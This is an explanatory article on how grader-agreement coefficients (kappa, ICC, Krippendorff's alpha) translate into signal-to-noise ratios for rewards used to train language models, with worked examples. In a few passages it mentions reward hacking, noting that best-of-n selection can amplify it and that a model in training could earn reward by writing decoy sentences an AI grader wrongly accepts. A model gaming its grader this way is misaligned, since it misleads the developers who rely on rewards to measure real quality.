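# From kappa, ICC and Krippendorff's alpha to the signal-to-noise ratio of a reward

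## What do kappa, ICC and alpha measure, and why does a training reward need more?

Cohen's kappa, the intraclass correlation (ICC) and Krippendorff's alpha measure how consistently graders score the same items. Researchers developed them for human judgments, such as two doctors reading the same scan or two examiners marking the same essay. AI developers now also apply them to the scores used to train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses to a prompt, a grader gives each response a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person, a second AI model or a program.

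Suppose an insurer has a language model draft decisions on appeals. Reviewers score each draft against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "cites the right clause of the policy" or "answers the claimant's main argument", and their scores serve as the reward. To check the quality of the grading, two reviewers score the same batch of drafts, and their kappa is 0.6. Most readers will think the grading is fairly good. It is harder to say what a kappa of 0.6 implies for the training run, including whether it means that 60% of something is sound and, if so, what that something is.

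A rubric can be turned into a reward with simple arithmetic. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave every criterion a weight (1.0 for essential ones, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional, 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid). An AI model judged each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight. A response that meets one essential and one optional criterion but misses an important one scores 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. If the grader wrongly marks the important criterion as met, the reward rises to 1. A second variant, in which the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating from 1 to 10, did better. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, it outperformed training on ratings given without a rubric by up to 31% (relative).

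*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the weighted sum as the general form of rubric-based rewards. These rewards extend reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can check the answer, but according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), they depend strongly on the quality of the grader.

### Reward as true score plus error

Psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, has an old model for imperfect grading, with roots in Charles Spearman's work of 1904. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, set it out for test scores, and it carries over to rewards directly:

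observed reward = true score + error

The observed reward is the number a response receives in one grading. The response's true score is the average it would receive over many gradings of the same kind, and the error is the observed reward minus the true score.

The true score is only an average of scores. Lee and Harris expressly set aside the idea that it is the real amount of whatever the test is meant to capture, so the word "true" is misleading. If every reviewer at the insurer favors long drafts, then length is part of a draft's true score. The phrase "of the same kind" also leaves the analyst a choice. An analyst may imagine the same reviewer grading the draft again next week, or a colleague grading it instead, and the two averages can differ. Lee and Harris hold that no single choice is right for all purposes, because it depends on what someone wants to conclude from the scores.

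Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the convenient measure of spread because it adds up when two quantities are uncorrelated:

variance of observed reward = variance of true scores + variance of error

In general the sum has a third term, twice the covariance of true score and error. That term is zero here because errors are deviations from a response's own average, so they average to zero for every response, whether its true score is high or low. Suppose the insurer's drafts have true scores with a standard deviation of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.15. The variances are 0.0400 and 0.0225, which sum to 0.0625, so the observed rewards have a standard deviation of 0.25. Reliability is the true-score share of that total variance, which is 0.0400 / 0.0625 = 0.64, and error makes up the other 0.36.

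Nobody can observe a true score, so we estimate reliability indirectly by grading every response twice. Both grades contain the same true score, and each has its own error. If those errors are unrelated and equally large on average, then whatever the two sets of scores have in common comes from the true scores, and the correlation between the sets equals the reliability. The errors must be unrelated because a mistake that both graders make on the same response can't be distinguished from true score.

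### Three coefficients from one table

The simplest case has two reviewers, A and B, who each mark the same 100 drafts pass or fail.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A fails | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The agreement rate is the share of drafts on which the two give the same mark, here 0.80. Its weakness is easy to see: two reviewers who passed everything would agree on everything, without having told a single good draft from a bad one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by taking out the agreement that the reviewers' pass rates alone would produce if each of them marked at random:

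kappa = (agreement rate − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each reviewer passes half the drafts. By chance they would both pass 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of them and both fail another 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.50. They actually agree on 0.80, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest that kappa is easier to understand through disagreement. The reviewers disagree on 20% of drafts, which is 0.4 times the 50% expected by chance, and kappa is 1 − 0.4 = 0.60. For the pair who pass everything, chance agreement is 1 and the formula becomes 0 / 0. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, uses this case as a warning about AI graders.

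Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement in the first place:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

As *Sparse Probability of Agreement* (2022) explains, to compute alpha the analyst first picks a distance between scores. For pass/fail marks, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. For a ten-point scale, it might be the squared difference, so that a 3 and a 9 count as much further apart than an 8 and a 9. Observed disagreement is the average distance between scores of the same response. Expected disagreement is the average distance between scores drawn from the whole pool, regardless of response. Alpha can be computed with missing scores, which helps when each reviewer sees only some of the responses.

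In the table, observed disagreement is 0.20. The pool holds 200 marks, half of them passes. After one draw, 100 of the remaining 199 marks are the opposite kind, so expected disagreement is 100 / 199, or about 0.503, and alpha is about 0.602.

The ICC is openly a ratio of variances. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the variance of interest plus the unwanted variance. It comes in several versions, which differ in what they treat as unwanted. The oldest is the one-way ICC, in which everything that separates two scores of the same response counts as error. For k scores per response the formula is:

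ICC = (between − within) / (between + (k − 1) × within)

"Between" is k times the variance of the responses' average scores, and "within" is the variance of individual scores around their own response's average. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* gives both formulas. In the table, a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. Eighty drafts average either 0 or 1, which is 0.5 away from the overall mean of 0.5, and the twenty split drafts average 0.5. "Between" is therefore 2 × (80 × 0.25) / 99 = 0.404. Only the split drafts have scores that differ from their own average. Each adds 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, for a total of 10, and dividing by 100 (200 scores minus 100 averages) gives a "within" of 0.100. The ICC is (0.404 − 0.100) / (0.404 + 0.100) = 0.304 / 0.504 = 0.603.

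The results, 0.600, 0.602 and 0.603, are nearly equal because all three coefficients estimate the same variance ratio for marks like these. *krippendorffsalpha* (2021) states that alpha and the ICC are identical for the one-way model. Read as a variance ratio, a result of 0.60 means that about 60% of the variance in the marks comes from differences between drafts and about 40% from error. Vanbelle and her co-authors advise caution with this reading because it treats a yes-or-no mark as a point on a continuous scale.

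With 100 drafts, the usual large-sample 95% interval for kappa runs from about 0.44 to 0.76, so the third decimals are meaningless. The main example in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, in which five obstetricians read 20 fetal heart traces, gives a kappa of 0.45 with an interval from 0.22 to 0.67. Reporting a coefficient from a small batch without an interval leaves out much of the result.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

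People often conflate three properties when they talk about "reliable grading." *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024) distinguishes the first two, agreement and reliability. Agreement is how close the scores given to the same item are to each other. Reliability is how well the scores distinguish between items in a particular population despite error.

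A reviewer who always gives one point more than a colleague never gives the same score, yet ranks the drafts in the same order. High agreement can also come with a much lower kappa. In another of Jarmak's examples, two graders both pass 85 of 100 items, both fail 5 and disagree on 10. They agree on 90% of the items, but kappa is only about 0.44. Almost every item passes, so there is little variation to detect, and ten disagreements are large relative to it.

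Reliability therefore depends on the pool of responses as much as on the grader. The insurer's reviewers have an error standard deviation of 0.15. If they grade drafts that are more alike, with true scores that have a standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.20, reliability falls from 0.64 to 0.31, even though their errors are no larger.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found the same dependence with an AI grader. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, checked short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdict on every item. On the 180 answers with usable output, KR-20, a coefficient that measures how consistently the checklist items rank the answers, was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect grader would therefore have had almost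 the same KR-20 as the model, which got 4.72% of verdicts wrong.

The match was close partly by luck, as Zhu acknowledges, because the errors happened to cluster in a way that raised the coefficient. Zhu's simulations are stronger evidence. They held the error rate at 4.72% and changed only how widely the answers differed, which moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. KR-20 is computed from a single grading and is only related to the three coefficients above, but any ratio with true-score variance in its numerator will also change with how widely the answers differ.

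Validity is whether the scores track real quality. To establish it, someone has to compare the scores with an outside standard, because repeated grading alone is not enough. Zhu made this comparison and found that the grading model accepted 10.4% of the checklist items that were absent from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Many of the absent items had been replaced with a decoy, a sentence about something related. A model in training could plausibly earn reward by writing such decoys, and no reliability coefficient would reveal the problem.

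Lee and Harris therefore classify systematic rater bias as a threat to validity, and note that estimates of reliability rarely account for it. If the insurer's reviewers all favour long drafts, for example, their shared preference spreads the true scores further apart and may well raise reliability.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations in which statistical tests on an AI grader's scores could produce far too many false positives, meaning apparent effects where none existed, even when the grader had high inter-rater statistics. With rating-scale data, the risk could even be highest when reliability was high. A higher kappa reduced the risk on pass/fail data but did not eliminate it.

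### Best-of-n selection and group-relative training

How much error a developer can tolerate in a reward depends on how the reward is used. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n responses to one prompt, the grader scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one without changing the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method as a search for high-reward output, in which a larger n makes it more likely that the candidates include a strong response. The same review warns that with a flawed reward, picking the top score can worsen reward hacking, where a response scores well without being good.

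*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example in which four candidate responses have real qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect grader picks the first. A grader that gives all four the same score leaves the choice to chance, so the expected quality is about 0.74. Only score differences among responses to the same prompt affect the choice. Scoring all four too high by the same amount therefore doesn't change it, and correctly recognising that the prompt is hard doesn't improve it.

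Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses the same kind of comparison to change the model itself. For each prompt, the current model writes a group of responses: 64 in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, 16 in those of Gunjal and colleagues. The algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

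Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size. If three of eight responses pass, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.484, so each pass gets an advantage of +1.29 and each fail −0.77. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards are identical and produce no update. Bay and Yearick (2026) build their whole analysis on this point in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If the grader wrongly passes one of the five failures in the first example, four responses pass and four fail, so the advantages become +1 and −1. The bad response's advantage rises from −0.77 to +1, while the advantage of each of the three good responses falls from +1.29 to +1.

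Neither procedure checks the scores. *DeepSeekMath* notes that training algorithms in general treat the reward as fully reliable, although about 20% of the labels are wrong even in PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of mathematical reasoning steps.

Researchers have begun to translate coefficients of agreement into shares of variance. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two older, small OpenAI models rate the same responses 50 times, found ICCs of 0.58 and 0.77, and concluded that 23 to 42% of the variance in the scores was measurement error. Dividing the true-score variance by the error variance then gives a signal-to-noise ratio.

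But those responses answered 29 different questions, while best-of-n and GRPO compare responses to a single prompt. Such a calculation also counts a misjudgment as signal if a model repeats it in all 50 ratings. The insurer's kappa of 0.6 has the same limitations. It describes two reviewers and one batch of drafts, which may barely have contained the differences that the training run will use. It therefore doesn't measure how much of the variation in reward used in training is signal.

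## How does a reliability coefficient become a signal-to-noise ratio?

The conversion takes one line of algebra. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) divides the true-score variance by the error variance. As shares of the total variance, these two are the reliability and one minus the reliability, so:

SNR = true-score variance / error variance = reliability / (1 − reliability)

The insurer's drafts have a reliability of 0.64, so their SNR is 0.64 / (1 − 0.64) = 1.78. Dividing the SNR by one plus the SNR gives the reliability again. If the reviewers' kappa of 0.6 is treated as a variance ratio, the SNR is 1.5. The choice of ICC for the formula depends on which differences between graders count as noise. The resulting SNR describes only the pool of responses used to compute the coefficient.

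The ratio comes from communications engineering, where it compares the strength of a transmission with the strength of the interference. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser applied it to reliability coefficients in a 1964 article. Brennan and Kane (1977), in *Signal/Noise Ratios for Domain-Referenced Tests*, then worked out versions for tests that compare a person with a fixed standard, such as a pass mark, instead of with other people. Their three ratios have the same noise but different signals, depending on the decision the score supports. The SNR of a reward also depends on the decision, so one grader can have different SNRs for picking the better of two drafts and for deciding whether a draft is good enough to send.

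| Reliability | Error share of variance | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |

The same increase in reliability raises the SNR more when reliability is already high. Going from 0.2 to 0.4 adds about 0.4 to the SNR, while going from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 2.5. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, prefers the SNR partly for this reason. Cutting the error variance to a third triples the SNR, whereas the change in reliability depends on where it started. In Brennan's example, raising a test's reliability from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more questions, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more.

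Brennan's conclusion that a low coefficient is easier to raise than a high one holds from the middle of the scale upward, but not at the very bottom. Going from 0.05 to 0.10 also takes 111% more questions, because the SNR has to rise from 0.053 to 0.111.

### Error size, correlation and the best guess at a true score

Error makes up a share of (1 − reliability) of the observed variance, so its standard deviation (SD) is:

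error SD = observed SD × √(1 − reliability)

For the insurer this is 0.25 × √0.36 = 0.15. If the errors are roughly normal, about two thirds of gradings land within 0.15 of the draft's true score. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) points out that this figure is in the units of the score and, in theory, doesn't depend on the population, which makes it useful for interpreting individual scores. Those units make it awkward for comparing measuring instruments. The figure is also an average, and Lee and Harris note that the error usually varies in size along the score scale. For example, a reviewer may grade hopeless drafts very consistently but middling ones erratically.

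Best-of-n selection and group-relative training use differences between responses. When two randomly chosen drafts are compared, the errors in both scores affect the difference, so the SD of the error rises to √2 × 0.15 = 0.21. The SD of the true difference rises by the same factor, to √2 × 0.20 = 0.28, so the SNR is still 1.78. With normal scores, a grader at this level puts two random drafts in the right order about 80% of the time, compared with about 72% for a grader with a reliability of 0.4.

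The correlation between observed and true scores is higher than the reliability. The only thing an observed reward has in common with the true score is the true score itself, so their covariance equals the true-score variance. Dividing by the two SDs leaves:

correlation of observed and true score = true-score SD / observed SD = √reliability

For the insurer, a reviewer's scores correlate with the true scores at 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80. Two reviewers' scores correlate with each other at only 0.64 because both sets contain error. Revelle and Condon (2014) show in *Reliability* that a score can't correlate with any outside criterion more strongly than with its own true score. If reliability is 0.6, the rewards correlate with the real quality of the drafts at √0.6 ≈ 0.77 at most, and the correlation could be far lower if the reviewers like the wrong things.

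The last companion quantity is the best guess at a draft's true score. Suppose the drafts average 0.60 and one of them gets 0.90. Such a high score probably owes something to luck as well as to merit, so the best guess is lower than 0.90. The statistician Truman Kelley's formula moves the score toward the mean:

estimated true score = mean + reliability × (observed reward − mean)

Here the shrunken estimate is 0.60 + 0.64 × 0.30 = 0.79. The multiplier is the slope of the straight line that best predicts true scores from observed ones. That slope is their covariance divided by the observed variance, which equals the reliability. The prediction has an error SD of observed SD × √(reliability × (1 − reliability)), or 0.12, compared with 0.15 for the raw score. Revelle and Condon's 2014 chapter used the larger error SD for the interval around the shrunken estimate, which makes the interval too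 wide. Their later tutorial, *Reliability from α to ω*, uses the smaller one.

Brennan (2012) describes two drawbacks of these more accurate estimates in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*. First, they are biased, so a truly excellent draft gets too low an estimate on average. Second, a response has a separate estimate for each group it belongs to. For example, the insurer could shrink the score of a draft about water damage toward the mean of all drafts or toward the mean of the water-damage drafts, and the two estimates would differ.

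If every response to a prompt shrinks by the same factor toward the same mean, their order stays the same and best-of-n picks the same winner. Group-relative advantages don't change either, because dividing by the group's SD cancels the factor. Shrinkage therefore helps a developer interpret rewards but doesn't improve their signal-to-noise ratio. Improving it takes more gradings or better ones.

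### Averaging several gradings

Suppose k graders score the same draft and the developer uses the average. Every grading contains the same true score, which averaging leaves alone. The errors partly cancel. If they are unrelated, the variance of their sum is k times the variance of one error, and dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k². The error variance of the average is thus 1/k of the original, so:

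SNR of the average = k × SNR of one grading

Converting both sides back to reliabilities gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

reliability of the average = k × reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × reliability)

The SNR version is easier to use. One reviewer at the insurer has a reliability of 0.6 and an SNR of 1.5. Two reviewers give an SNR of 3, which is a reliability of 0.75, and four give an SNR of 6, which is a reliability of 0.86. A developer who wants a reliability of 0.9 needs an SNR of 9, and therefore six reviewers per draft. A reliability of 0.95 requires an SNR of 19, and therefore thirteen reviewers.

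Averaging can make ratings dependable even when single ratings are unreliable. In *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026), 921 people rated how strongly various properties apply to a word, either alone or in a sentence. The ICCs for a single rater were 0.40, 0.27 and 0.24 in the three conditions, and those for the average of eight raters were 0.84, 0.74 and 0.72. These figures illustrate the Spearman–Brown formula but don't test it, because single-rating and averaged ICCs of this type obey it exactly when they come from the same data, according to *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026). Testing the formula would require collecting a second set of eight ratings and correlating the two averages.

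The derivation assumes that all k gradings have the same true score, equally large errors and unrelated errors. The last assumption matters most, because averaging doesn't remove an error that all the graders share, and that error then counts as signal. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) uses the formula for a panel of five AI graders from different providers. It describes the assumption that graders are interchangeable as only an approximation and treats the projected reliability as an upper bound, which seems the right way to read any such projection.

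In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, additional gradings by the same AI model also brought little improvement after about 20. Spearman–Brown predicts this sort of flattening. Starting from the lower of that study's two ICCs, 0.58, the average of 20 independent gradings would have a reliability of 0.965, and 30 more would raise it only to 0.986, though the SNR would still rise from 28 to 69.

Shrinkage can change the ranking when some responses have more gradings than others. Suppose one of the insurer's drafts has a single score of 0.95 and another averages 0.90 over four reviewers. If one grading has a reliability of 0.64, the average of four has a reliability of 0.88. Shrinking both scores toward an overall mean of 0.60 gives estimates of 0.82 for the first draft and 0.86 for the second, so the second draft ranks higher despite its lower raw score.

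### What noise costs in best-of-4 selection

Best-of-n selection shows how much a given SNR matters in practice, and the effect is easy to calculate if true scores and errors are both normally distributed. The highest of four random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.03 SDs above the mean, so a grader without error choosing among four responses would pick one whose true score is, on average, 1.03 true-score SDs above the mean.

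A noisy grader picks a response whose *observed* reward is 1.03 observed SDs above average. By Kelley's formula, only a fraction of that lead, equal to the reliability, is real. One observed SD equals the true-score SD divided by √reliability, so the expected gain is:

gain from best-of-4 = 1.03 × √reliability, in true-score SDs

At a reliability of 0.4, this comes to 1.03 × 0.63 = 0.65. Although 60% of the variance in the grades is error, selection still achieves 63% of the gain it would with a perfect grader.

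The winner's score is much less trustworthy than the choice of winner. If the true-score SD is 0.20 and reliability is 0.4, the observed SD is 0.32. The winning draft will appear 0.33 better than average but will really be only 0.13 better. Fresh graders would give the same draft a lower score. Revelle and Condon describe the same effect in trainee pilots. With a mean of 50, an SD of 20 and a reliability of 0.5, a pilot who scores 75.6 on one flight should score about 62.8 on the next. Instructors who praise good flights and then see worse ones wrongly conclude that praise does harm.

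The table also gives the gain for sixteen responses, where the highest draw lies 1.77 SDs above the mean on average.

| Reliability | SNR | Gain, best of 4 | Gain, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 1.12 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 1.37 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.92 | 1.58 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.98 | 1.68 |
| no error | infinite | 1.03 | 1.77 |

Raising the SNR from 0.25 to 0.67 increases the gain from selection by 41%, but raising it from 4 to 9 increases the gain by only 6%. A high SNR can therefore make the benefit for selection seem larger than it is. A high reliability can also make it hard to see how much work was needed to achieve it.

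The model can also be used to decide how to divide a fixed number of gradings among responses. Suppose a developer can collect sixteen gradings per prompt, each with a reliability of 0.4. Grading four responses four times each raises the reliability to 0.73 and yields a gain of 0.88. Grading eight responses twice yields 1.08, and grading sixteen responses once yields 1.12. If responses are easy to produce, it is better to grade more of them than to grade each one more times, at least while the normal model holds. However, a larger n also increases the risk of reward hacking.

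Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, provide some evidence for the normal model. They used a large reward model in place of people's real preferences and sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons between those responses and optimised against the smaller models, using best-of-n and another method. The gains closely matched a formula derived from independent normal draws and noisy feedback, with an R² of 97 to 99%. But much of the error came from training a small model on limited data, rather than from a grader scoring the same response differently on two occasions. The results therefore support the general shape of the normal model more strongly than the exact factor of √reliability.

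### The uncertainty of a converted ratio

A reliability estimated from a small batch is uncertain, and the conversion magnifies the uncertainty at the upper end. A small change in reliability changes the SNR by 1 / (1 − reliability)² times as much, so the standard errors (SE) are related by:

SE of SNR ≈ SE of reliability / (1 − reliability)²

At a reliability of 0.5 the multiplier is 4. At 0.8 it is 25, and at 0.9 it is 100.

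It is better to convert the ends of a reliability's interval directly than to calculate a standard error for the SNR. A reliability of 0.80 with a 95% interval from 0.70 to 0.90 becomes an SNR of 4 with an interval from 2.3 to 9. The reliability's standard error of about 0.05 gives the SNR a standard error of about 1.3. Adding and subtracting two of these would give an interval from about 1.5 to 6.5, which is misleading because the SNR rises more and more steeply as reliability increases. The insurer's kappa of 0.60, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.76, becomes an SNR of 1.5 with an interval from 0.8 to 3.2. From those 100 drafts, the insurer can't tell whether the noise is somewhat larger than the signal or only a third as large.

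For continuous scores with normal errors, an exact interval exists. Li and Ni give the standard result for the one-way ICC of an average of K gradings: (1 − estimated ICC) / (1 − true ICC) follows an F distribution, a standard distribution for ratios of variances. Rearranged for the SNR, this becomes:

(1 + true SNR of the average) / (1 + estimated SNR of the average) follows an F distribution

With 100 responses and two gradings each, 95% of that distribution lies between about 0.67 and 1.49. If the estimated SNR is 1.5 for one grading, it is 3 for the average of two. The true value for the average then lies between 4 × 0.67 − 1 = 1.7 and 4 × 1.49 − 1 = 5.0, and halving these gives 0.85 to 2.5 for a single grading.

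Li and Ni also show that a formula can fail badly when it divides by an estimate that may be close to zero. They computed correlations between two measures of how hard an image is for a model to learn, then corrected them for noise in the usual way, dividing by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Some of the estimated reliabilities were near zero or negative. In 70 of 100 image classes the corrected correlation was larger than 1, which is impossible for a true correlation, and the largest was about 24,000.

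The SNR has the same weakness when reliability is close to 1, because it divides by one minus the reliability. A reliability of 0.97 converts to an SNR of 32 and one of 0.99 to 99, but few batches are large enough to tell those two reliabilities apart. Averaging SNRs across batches is risky for the same reason. Two batches with reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.90 have SNRs of 2.3 and 9, which average 5.7, while their average reliability of 0.80 corresponds to an SNR of 4.

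### Why "substantial" is not a signal-to-noise ratio

Many papers describe a coefficient with a verbal label. On a widely used scale for kappa, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", which covers SNRs from about 1.6 to 4. The National Research Council labels reliabilities of 0.6 to 0.7 "marginal", 0.7 to 0.8 "acceptable", 0.8 to 0.9 "very good" and anything higher "excellent". A coefficient of 0.65, which has an SNR of about 1.9, is therefore substantial on one scale and marginal on the other. The Council calls the accepted standards vague and says that they depend on what is being measured.

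Labels such as "poor" also don't show how many gradings went into the score. *The Coin Flip Judge?* cites a convention that calls ICCs below 0.60 "poor to moderate". By that standard, a single rater in the least consistent condition of Kolling and colleagues' study is poor, with an ICC of 0.24. The average of eight such raters has an ICC of 0.72, which the National Research Council would count as acceptable, even though the individual raters are no more consistent.

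We also can't tell from a label such as "poor" or "substantial" whether the grading is good enough for its purpose. At a reliability of 0.4, which is poor on most scales, best-of-4 selection still gets nearly two thirds of the possible gain. At 0.64, which counts as "substantial", the insurer's error SD is 0.15, so a draft with a true score of 0.70 will score below a pass mark of 0.60 about one time in four.

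## When are kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also variance ratios?

The SNR formula accepts any number between 0 and 1, but the result is a signal-to-noise ratio only if that number is a share of variance. The ICC is defined as a share of variance. Kappa and alpha compare observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, so whether they are variance ratios depends on how they measure disagreement.

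Kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are also variance ratios when disagreement is measured by squared differences. The average squared difference between two scores drawn at random from a pool is twice the variance of the pool. For two scores of the same response, it is twice the error variance, because the true score cancels. Dividing the second average by the first gives the error share of the variance, and one minus that share is the reliability.

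### Quadratically weighted kappa

Ordinary kappa treats a 1 and a 4 as no worse a disagreement than a 3 and a 4. In 1968 Cohen introduced weighted kappa, which lets some disagreements count for more than others. Linear weights count the steps between two grades, and quadratic weights square that number. De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, use an example in which two observers rated the same teacher on 35 items, from 1 (predominantly weak) to 4 (predominantly strong). Converted from proportions to counts, the ratings are:

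| | B: 1 | B: 2 | B: 3 | B: 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A: 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A: 3 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 0 | 18 |
| A: 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 1 | 6 | 24 | 4 | 35 |

The observers disagreed on eight items, each time by one step, so observed disagreement is 8 / 35 = 0.229 under all three sets of weights. Expected disagreement is 0.586 without weights, 0.715 with linear weights and 0.998 with quadratic weights, so the three kappas are 0.61, 0.68 and 0.77. The SNR formula gives 1.6, 2.1 and 3.4 for these kappas, but only the last is a ratio of variances.

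The reason is visible when quadratic kappa is written in terms of the observers' means, variances and covariance, where n is the number of items:

quadratic kappa = 2 × covariance / (variance of A + variance of B + n/(n − 1) × (mean of A − mean of B)²)

For the teacher's ratings, this is 0.792 / (0.575 + 0.398 + 0.054) = 0.77. The covariance in the numerator measures the variation that the two sets of scores share. The last term in the denominator is there because the observers differed in leniency, with an average score of 3.11 for observer A and 2.89 for observer B.

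Joseph Fleiss and Cohen showed in 1973 that quadratic kappa approximates the two-way ICC for absolute agreement, which counts differences in leniency as noise. Warrens (2014), in *Corrected Zegers-ten Berge Coefficients Are Special Cases of Cohen's Weighted Kappa*, writes both as fractions with the same numerator. The denominators differ by an amount that shrinks as the batch grows. With 35 items, the ICC is 0.776 and quadratic kappa is 0.771.

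Without the leniency term, the formula gives 0.81, which is the ICC for uses where differences in leniency don't matter. Warrens states that the two ICCs coincide in large batches, but this holds only if the graders have equal means, because a real difference in leniency doesn't shrink as the batch grows.

Quadratic weights also assume that the grades are evenly spaced. If a developer converts grades into rewards in some other way, the weights should be based on the squared differences between the rewards. Warrens's version of Fleiss and Cohen's result covers this case because it allows any numerical values for the categories. For example, suppose a 4 earns a reward of 1 and every other grade earns 0. Observer A gave eleven 4s and observer B gave four, all on items that A had also rated 4. The kappa for that reward is 0.44, so the SNR falls from 3.4 to 0.8 with the same ratings.

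### Pass/fail marks

With two categories there is only one size of disagreement, so the unweighted, linear and quadratic kappas are identical. Ordinary kappa on pass/fail marks can therefore be a variance ratio too. Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, explains which variances it compares. Each response has its own probability of passing, equal to the share of passes it would receive over many independent gradings. That probability is its true score. If P is the overall pass rate, then:

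kappa = variance of the pass probabilities / (P × (1 − P))

The denominator is the total variance of a mark that is either 0 or 1. The insurer's reviewers passed half the drafts, so the total variance is 0.25. Their kappa was 0.6, so 0.15 of that variance is signal and 0.10 is error. The SNR is 1.5, as before.

In Kraemer's model, kappa can also be interpreted without variances, as the difference in average pass probability between responses that have passed once and responses that have failed once. If one of the insurer's reviewers passes a draft, the next reviewer will pass it 80% of the time, compared with 20% if the first reviewer fails it, so kappa is 0.6.

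The error variance differs between drafts, and the SNR uses the average. For example, a draft with a pass probability of 0.5 has an error variance of 0.25, while one with a pass probability of 0.95 has an error variance of about 0.05.

Kappa for pass/fail marks has several versions because chance agreement can be defined in several ways. Cohen's kappa uses each grader's own pass rate. Scott's pi, an older coefficient for two graders, uses the pooled pass rate. So does Fleiss' kappa, which extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, to more than two graders. Blackman and Koval (1993), in *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables*, showed that Scott's and Cohen's coefficients are both ICCs, but under analysis-of-variance models that divide the variance of scores among its sources differently.

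According to Vanbelle and colleagues, Cohen's kappa is very close to a two-way ICC, and Scott's and Fleiss' coefficients are very close to a one-way ICC, especially with more than 20 responses. The choice between the two versions often makes little difference. In their example with five obstetricians, one called 60% of the heart traces abnormal and the others called 30 to 45% abnormal, yet the two versions of kappa were 0.45 and 0.44.

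A third version, sometimes called PABAK, sets chance agreement at 50% whatever the pass rates. It isn't a variance ratio. Two reviewers who each pass 90% of drafts at random will agree on 82% of them, which gives a PABAK of 0.64 and an apparent SNR of 1.8, although the true SNR is zero.

### Alpha with squared distance

The derivation in *krippendorffsalpha* models each score as a true score plus an error, and assumes that the true scores and errors are independent and normally distributed. The one-way ICC is then one minus the ratio of the error variance to the total variance. To estimate the error variance, we add up the squared deviations of all scores from their own response's average and divide by the number of scores minus the number of responses. To estimate the total variance, we add up the squared deviations of all scores from the overall mean and divide by the number of scores minus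 one.

Finally, we rewrite both sums as squared differences between pairs of scores, using the link between differences and variances from the start of this section. The averages drop out, leaving one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, which is Krippendorff's alpha. In the teacher example, each of the eight split items adds 0.5 to the first sum, so the error variance is 4 / 35 = 0.114. The total variance is 34 / 69 = 0.493, so alpha is 0.768.

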